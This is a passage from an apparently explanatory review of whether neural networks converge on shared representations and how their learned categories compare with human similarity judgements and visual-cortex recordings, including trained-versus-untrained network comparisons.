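In both networks, the tree links the dog to the cat, the cat to the spade and the spade to the hammer. Each photograph also has the same nearest neighbour in both. But the distance from cat to spade is four times the distance from dog to cat in network A, and fourteen times in network B.

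You et al. tested 204 pairs of image and language models. After null calibration, every pair agreed significantly more than chance on both neighbours and the tree, and larger models generally agreed more. The neighbour and tree scores had a correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. They conclude that the models converge on which items are related beyond local neighbourhoods.

However, the tree's score reflects global structure only weakly. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links join nearest neighbours, and the two scores were bound to be related. Broad divisions depend on the few links that join large groups. In the example, only the link from the cat to the spade connects animals with tools. In a tree of 1,023 links, disagreement about a handful of such links would hardly change the score.

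You and colleagues then required shared links to have similar lengths as well. After putting both networks' distances on a common scale, they gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log(length in one network / length in the other)| / τ),

where a smaller τ (here a tolerance, not the threshold from null calibration) demands closer agreement. The last two columns give the share of the original score that remained.

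| Tolerance τ | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbours | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Judging very roughly from the figures, the lengths of shared links often seem to differ by about 10%. Even a 10% difference may be a large part of the variation between distances, because most distances can be nearly equal when representations have many values.

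The scores have to fall as the tolerance shrinks, as You and colleagues acknowledge, but the advantage of larger models also shrank, which is more informative. Larger models agree more about which inputs belong together, but their agreement about how far apart those inputs are does not increase to the same extent. This was true of both the neighbour and tree scores, and of 143 pairs of video and language models. The two scores differed mainly when the tolerance was very strict. At a tolerance of 0.0001, 89.7% of the image–language pairs still agreed significantly on neighbours, compared with 40.2% on the tree.

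When comparing categories across networks, whether photographs have the same nearest neighbours matters more than whether they are the same distances apart. Giving each photograph the label of its nearest neighbour would produce the same labels in networks A and B, although B puts animals much further from tools. The distances reflect how much a category dominates the geometry. Lampinen and colleagues' experiments showed that this can vary widely even between features that a network has learned equally well, so there is little reason to expect different networks to have the same distances.

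Even if networks agreed perfectly on which inputs are neighbours, we still wouldn't know which category they share. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the *disjunction problem* in philosophy. If a state occurs in response to dogs, and sometimes to foxes at dusk, why does it represent "dog" rather than "dog or fox at dusk"? The paper argues that similarity scores can't settle such questions, and that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis may need to account for how networks use their representations in a task. If nearly all the dogs in a collection of photographs stand on grass, many networks could share a category that is "things on lawns" rather than "dog". Testing them on dogs indoors and on lawns without dogs would help distinguish the two.

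## Do the learned categories match those of people and brains?

Trained networks may group photographs in the same way as one another but differently from people. Measuring how well a trained network's groups match people's also requires an untrained network as a baseline, because even random layers preserve the resemblance between photographs of dogs and cats.

### Picking the odd one out

Psychologists infer a person's representation of a dog from judgements, because they can't record it as a list of numbers. In the *odd-one-out task*, a person sees three photographs and picks the one least like the other two. If the photographs show a dog, a cat and a hammer, someone who picks the hammer has treated the dog and the cat as the most similar pair. If a wolf replaces the hammer, the same person may pick the cat. The similarity of the dog and the cat is the share of trials, over many different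 third photographs, in which people pick the third photograph.

A public collection of 4.7 million of these judgements covers 1,854 photographs, one for each kind of object in a database called THINGS. The photographs can form about 1.06 billion triplets, so people have judged fewer than one in 200. To fill in the rest, researchers give each photograph a strength on several dozen dimensions and adjust the strengths until they predict people's choices as well as possible. These dimensions work like those in the earlier comparison of 162 image networks.

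Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, gave the same task to VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For any three photographs, they calculated the dot product of each pair of representations in the last layer before the output. They treated the pair with the largest product as the most similar and the remaining photograph as the odd one out. They simulated 20 million choices among 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects and derived dimensions from those choices in the same way. They found 70 dimensions for the network, compared with 68 for people.

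Two raters labelled each dimension as semantic (such as food or technology), visual (such as round or green), a mixture of the two, or unclear. Most of the human dimensions were semantic. The network and four others had more visual and mixed dimensions. Using text embeddings instead of raters showed a similar visual bias. In VGG-16 the bias was stronger in earlier layers, which suggests that some of it comes from the pixels. According to the 2024 preprint of the same paper, the similarities derived from people and from the network correlated at 0.55. CLIP, a network trained to match photographs with their captions, had a smaller visual bias.

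A visual bias doesn't mean that the semantic categories are missing. Here is a made-up example with two dimensions:

| Photograph | Animal | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Fern | 0 | 1 |

If "animal" counts twice as much as "green", the lizard has a similarity of 2 with the dog and 1 with the fern, so the fern is the odd one out. If "green" counts twice as much as "animal", the dog is the odd one out. A linear probe for "animal" would be perfectly accurate in both cases.

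### Adding people's similarities to a network

Networks can match people well on some kinds of distinction and badly on others. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected new judgements from people about which of three images was the odd one out. Some triplets showed things from very different categories, some showed things from a single category, and some tested where one category ends and another begins.

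They also tried to make networks more like people. They first fitted a linear transformation (plus a constant) of a large image model's representations to the THINGS judgements. The resulting "teacher" matched people's choice of the odd one out 61.7% of the time, where guessing would score 33.3% and people's own consistency sets a ceiling of 66.7%. They then used the teacher to group ImageNet photographs into clusters, drew triplets from the clusters, and used the teacher again to estimate how likely each photograph was to be the odd one out. Finally, they further trained several other image networks to reproduce these estimates. The table shows how often these networks agreed with people's majority choice on the new judgements.

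| Kind of triplet | Before further training | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Category boundaries | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Networks can score above the level of agreement among people because individuals often depart from the majority choice.

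An image classifier called ViT-B has the worst score in the table, 36.1%, which is barely better than guessing. Yet image classifiers were close to the human level on category boundaries. Neural collapse would produce this pattern, since it leaves a dog no closer to a cat than to a truck. Before the further training, ViT-B placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but afterwards it placed them near other animals.

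The teacher's score suggests that the large model already contained most of what it needed to imitate people. A linear transformation can stretch some directions and shrink others, but it can't separate groups that weren't already linearly separable. Broad categories such as "animal" were probably already decodable but had too little influence on the distances. But researchers fit the transformation to human judgements, so, like a probe, it learns part of the task. Fitting the same transformation to an untrained network would show how much of the 61.7% depends on what the large model learned.

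The further training also improved the networks' accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons when they had to classify photographs after seeing one labelled example of each class. It also made the networks less certain about the triplets that people took longer to judge. For triplets from very different categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

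### Where language models draw the line around "bird"

People see some members of a category as better examples than others. Most consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three psychology experiments from the 1970s in which people rated how well items fit a category. The experiments cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, fruit and birds.

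Shani and colleagues tested over 40 language models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. To find the categories the models formed, they used *k-means*, an algorithm that divides embeddings into a chosen number of groups and keeps each embedding as close as possible to its group's average. They chose as many groups as there were human categories, then compared the two groupings using *adjusted mutual information*, a score that is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for identical groupings.

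The models' input embeddings, which don't depend on context, scored about 0.45 on average, while the best layer of each model scored about 0.55. BERT-large scored 0.60, although it has only 340 million parameters. But the older word embeddings word2vec and GloVe did about as well as the best layers of recent models, even though choosing the best layer gave the language models an advantage. Most of the agreement with human category boundaries therefore requires little more than word co-occurrence.

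This agreement does require training, however. Shani and colleagues tested 57 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, a language model with public training data. Agreement was close to zero at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 steps, as expected, since word embeddings start out random. It reached about 0.45 by step 100,000 and rose only slowly after that.

The models matched people's judgments of typicality much less closely than they matched people's categories. For each item, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared these similarities with people's typicality ratings. In the input embeddings, the rank correlation was below 0.15 for most models trained to predict the next word, 0.38 for BERT, and roughly 0.25 to 0.40 for word2vec, GloVe and similar models. The layers that best separated the categories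 matched people's ratings even less well than the input embeddings did.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress their concepts more than people do, and lose nuance as a result. They base this on a score that is the sum of the number of bits a word's group provides about which word it is and the spread, meaning the average squared distance of the words from their group's average. Lower scores are better. Dividing the four-number embeddings of canary, salmon, oak and rose from the co-occurrence example into animals and plants gives 1 bit and a spread of 0.25, for a total of 1.25. Pairing canary with oak and salmon with rose also gives 1 bit, but the spread is 0.40, for a total of 1.40.

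The models' clusters scored better than the human categories on this measure. This is weak evidence of a difference in strategy, because k-means minimizes the spread within groups, and spread is one of the two quantities in the score. Its clusters therefore have an advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes.

### Concepts from descriptions

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came to a more favourable conclusion about language models. They gave a model a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", rather than a single word, and asked for the word it described. LLaMA3-70B produced exactly the right word for 79.5% of descriptions of THINGS objects when the prompt began with one solved example, and for 89.5% when it began with 24. Xu and colleagues took the activation from which the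 model predicted the word as its representation of the concept.

These representations were stable, in that the similarities between concepts with 24 examples in the prompt had a correlation of 0.97 with those with 120 examples. Xu and colleagues then used the representations to predict two sets of human judgements, the SimLex-999 ratings of how similar 999 pairs of words are and the THINGS odd-one-out choices. They compared the model with FastText, a later relative of word2vec, and with *sense vectors*, which give each meaning of a word its own embedding.

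| Representation | SimLex-999 (rank correlation) | THINGS (choices predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| FastText | 0.464 | 43.5% |
| Sense vectors | 0.513 | 49.7% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.776 | 52.4% |

On SimLex-999, the language model did far better than the sense vectors. On the odd-one-out task, it scored 19 points above guessing, and the sense vectors alone accounted for 16 of those points. Text models are unlikely to reach the ceiling on that task, because people judged photographs, and a description may leave out an object's colour or shape.

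The comparison also gave the language model more information than FastText, because the language model received a whole description, which may contain words like "bird" or "tool", while FastText received only the object's name. Averaging the FastText embeddings of all the words in the description would be a fairer baseline. An untrained transformer given the same descriptions would show how much similarity comes just from words the descriptions share.

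### Why the two studies disagree

Shani and colleagues disagree with Xu and colleagues, who emphasize how closely language models match people, but much of the disagreement comes from what they measured. A typicality test ranks members of one category, such as different birds. SimLex-999 ranks word pairs that range from near-synonyms to words with little in common, so a model can get a high correlation without distinguishing finely among birds. The correlations of 0.776 and 0.15 are therefore not comparable.

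The word "bird" may also be a poor stand-in for a typical bird. Writers use "bird" when the species doesn't matter and "robin" when it does, so the two words can occur in different kinds of sentences even though robins are typical birds. Measuring the distance from "robin" to the average of all the bird words would avoid this problem.

The studies also differ on static word embeddings, which rival language models in one and fall well behind in the other. This is probably because co-occurrence is a good guide to broad categories but a poor guide to similarity. "Coffee" and "cup" often appear together without being similar, and people rated similarity, not association, for SimLex-999. Training a language model seems to improve little on simpler embeddings in separating furniture, fruit and birds, but quite a lot in matching finer judgements of similarity. If the representations that Xu and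 colleagues derived from descriptions also predicted typicality, the weak correlations in the other study would reflect its inputs more than the models.

### Comparing networks with visual cortex

Brain recordings don't depend on a person's choice of answer. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of neurons, in small cubes of brain tissue called *voxels*. Researchers mostly compare networks with two parts of the visual system. The *primary visual cortex*, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to receive visual input and responds to simple features such as edges and contrast. The *inferior temporal cortex*, or IT, comes much later in visual processing and is involved in recognising objects.

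One way to compare a network with a brain area is representational similarity analysis, which correlates the distances between images in the two systems. The other is an *encoding model*, which predicts each voxel's response to an image as a weighted sum of the network's activations. If X contains the activations and Y the voxel responses, a program finds the table of weights W that minimizes

|Y − XW|² + λ|W|²,

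where λ penalises large weights. This is called *ridge regression*. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual responses to new images.

An encoding model is in effect a linear probe that predicts a voxel's response instead of a category. It has the same weakness, because an untrained network can score well even if its distances between images are nothing like the brain's.

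### What untrained networks can explain

Early comparisons gave conflicting answers. In *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, Truzzi and Cusack (2020) used representational similarity analysis to compare two versions of AlexNet with inferior temporal cortex (IT). They tested each version untrained, trained with labels, and trained without labels. An untrained version matched IT better than the trained ones, and they concluded that architecture contributed more than learned weights.

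Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, found, by contrast, that trained networks matched the responses of human IT to 62 images of objects better than untrained ones did. They tested nine architectures, and all of the trained networks did well once they adjusted how much each of a network's main patterns of activity contributed to the distances between images. This adjustment improved the match much as the linear transformation did for human judgements, because the trained networks contained useful distinctions but in different proportions from the brain.

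The answer may also depend on the animal. *How well do deep neural networks trained on object recognition characterize the mouse visual system?* (2019) reports that a convolutional network predicted neural responses in several mouse visual areas equally well with trained and with random weights. This may be because those areas are not for recognising objects.

Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) made the strongest case for architecture in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they compared dozens of very wide networks with random weights to brain recordings from monkeys and humans. Convolutional networks matched the recordings nearly as well as classic trained models if each stage pooled over space, leaving fewer positions, and applied many more filters than the one before. Widening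 other types of network helped much less.

That last comparison shows that width isn't enough. Convolution and pooling build in tolerance to movement, which IT also has, and this may explain the difference. The result still depends on a regression fitted to brain data, so it shows that the information is easy to extract from these networks, not that they organise images as the brain does. In their commentary *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, Wang and Ponce (2025) conclude more cautiously that structure alone can help to explain the match.

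*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* (2025) reports that some networks with random weights beat trained image classifiers on both kinds of comparison. But the researchers found these architectures with an evolutionary search that kept the ones most similar to the brain. Choosing architectures this way is a form of learning from brain data, so these networks aren't a baseline without learning, even though their weights were never trained.

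Random networks seem to predict brain responses best in early visual areas. In a doctoral thesis, Farahat (2025) reports that sufficiently complex convolutional networks with random weights predict responses well in early visual cortex but not in late visual cortex. This makes sense if early areas mainly respond to local contrast and texture, which random filters also pick up, while late areas respond to combinations of features that a random network is unlikely to contain.

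### A disputed advantage in V1

Nils Leutenegger, an independent researcher, reported earlier in 2026 that an untrained network matched V1 better than a trained one, and made a related claim in *Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1*. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (November 2026), Leutenegger traced the advantage to how the analysis treated each voxel's average response.

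The original result came from three people's responses to 720 THINGS photographs and a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In a representational similarity analysis, the untrained network's correlation with V1 was 0.030 higher than the trained network's, with a 95% interval from 0.018 to 0.042. All the correlations were small, between 0.008 and 0.053. When Leutenegger used ridge regression on the same data, the trained network scored 0.021 to 0.045 higher, depending on how much spatial detail went into the regression.

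The choice of analysis can reverse the result. Suppose V1 has three voxels, and every image produces the same profile, (−1, 0, 1), multiplied by an amplitude that depends on the image's contrast. Each image also adds its own pattern, which is (1, −2, 1) for one image and the opposite, (−1, 2, −1), for another.

| Amplitude | First image | Second image | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, −2, 2) | (−2, 2, 0) | −0.5 |
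| 10 | (−9, −2, 11) | (−11, 2, 9) | 0.94 |

At high contrast, the responses to the two images seem almost identical because the shared profile is much larger than the pattern specific to each image. Subtracting each voxel's average response to the two images leaves only those patterns, and the correlation becomes −1 in both rows. Leutenegger's original analysis had left a shared profile in the THINGS data, so the distances for V1 largely reflected how strongly the voxels responded to each image, which depends on contrast. The untrained network's distances also reflected response strength, more than the trained network's did, so they resembled V1's.

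Removing the average profile reduced the untrained network's advantage from 0.030 to 0.005. Leutenegger predicted that leaving the profile in could create the advantage in another collection, the Natural Scenes Dataset. The advantage appeared in all eight participants, averaging 0.116, and disappeared (−0.009) after Leutenegger removed the effect of response strength from both tables. With the dataset's standard normalisation, none of 28 analyses favoured the untrained network. In the THINGS data, 5 of 28 favoured the untrained network, 9 favoured the trained one, and 14 were inconclusive.

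The explanation is well supported for this small network, since it correctly predicted the result in new data. It is less well supported for larger networks, since 24 of the 88 predictions that Leutenegger wrote down before running the analyses failed, including some about networks trained on ImageNet. The explanation also doesn't apply directly to Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner's results, which come from regression and mainly concern later areas.

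Leutenegger also tested a simpler baseline, which did better than either network. It described each image with two numbers, average brightness and average local contrast, and used them in the same regression. In the THINGS data, these predicted V1 with a correlation of 0.081, compared with 0.064 for the trained network's 32 channel averages. The baseline stayed ahead when both received more spatial detail, and it beat every network in the Natural Scenes Dataset. A small difference between trained and untrained weights is therefore weak evidence about what the brain learns to distinguish.

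### What learning adds

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of DINOv3 from scratch to separate the effects of model size, amount of training and type of image, in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They used encoding models to compare these networks with fMRI recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset and with magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which track the brain's responses over time by measuring its magnetic fields.

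The largest DINOv3 model predicted voxel responses with an average correlation of 0.03 before training and 0.09 after. The trained model's correlation in the best voxel was 0.45. The untrained model had about a third of the final average correlation, but only about a ninth of the explained variance, which is roughly the square of the correlation. DINOv3 is a transformer and lacks most of the built-in assumptions of a convolutional network, so an untrained convolutional network might start higher.

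Model size made less difference than training. Among four smaller versions with 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, the final correlations ranged from 0.096 to 0.107. Larger models gained most in areas far from V1.

Raugel and colleagues also trained three identical networks on 10 million images each, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three predicted brain activity better after training, so some of what they learned must be common to very different kinds of image. But the network trained on everyday photographs did best, even in V1, so the choice of training images affects the match to early visual cortex too, at least for this architecture.

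Training also made the order of the layers match the order of the brain's responses to an image. In the trained model, early layers best predicted the first responses and late layers best predicted the later ones, with a correlation of 0.96 between a layer's depth and the time of its best prediction. In the untrained model, the correlation was negative, and the deepest layers were best at predicting early responses. An untrained network can therefore predict some brain activity without processing images in the same sequence as the brain.

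Raugel and colleagues measured how much training the model needed to reach half of its final score in each brain area. This *half time* was longest in the prefrontal cortex, and its correlation with an area's distance from V1 was 0.91. They point out that the areas with long half times are also those that grow most between infancy and adulthood.

However, half times partly depend on the score before training. An area that starts at 40% of its final score reaches half of that score after only a sixth of its total gain, while an area that starts at 10% needs almost half of its gain. Random networks tend to do better in early visual areas, so those areas could have shorter half times even if the model learned about all areas at the same speed. Measuring the time to half of the *gain* would correct for this.

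The evidence that training improves the match to the brain is more consistent in areas that respond to objects than in V1, though not conclusive. In the THINGS data, Leutenegger's trained network matched the object-selective lateral occipital cortex better than the untrained one in all 36 combinations of settings, and the difference was statistically clear in 20. But none of six larger ImageNet networks showed a clear advantage from training in all four analyses that tested for one. In monkeys, Mahner and colleagues' trained networks predicted inferior temporal (IT) cortex about twice as well as untrained ones.

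This learning doesn't require category labels. DINOv3 was trained without them, and Passi (2025) reports that a simple unsupervised method, applied to a fairly small sample of images, strongly improved a convolutional network's predictions of visual cortex. Freezing the first half of that network's layers afterward had little effect on how well it learned to classify images. Labels may therefore matter mainly for the later layers, which have to separate differences between categories from other differences between images.
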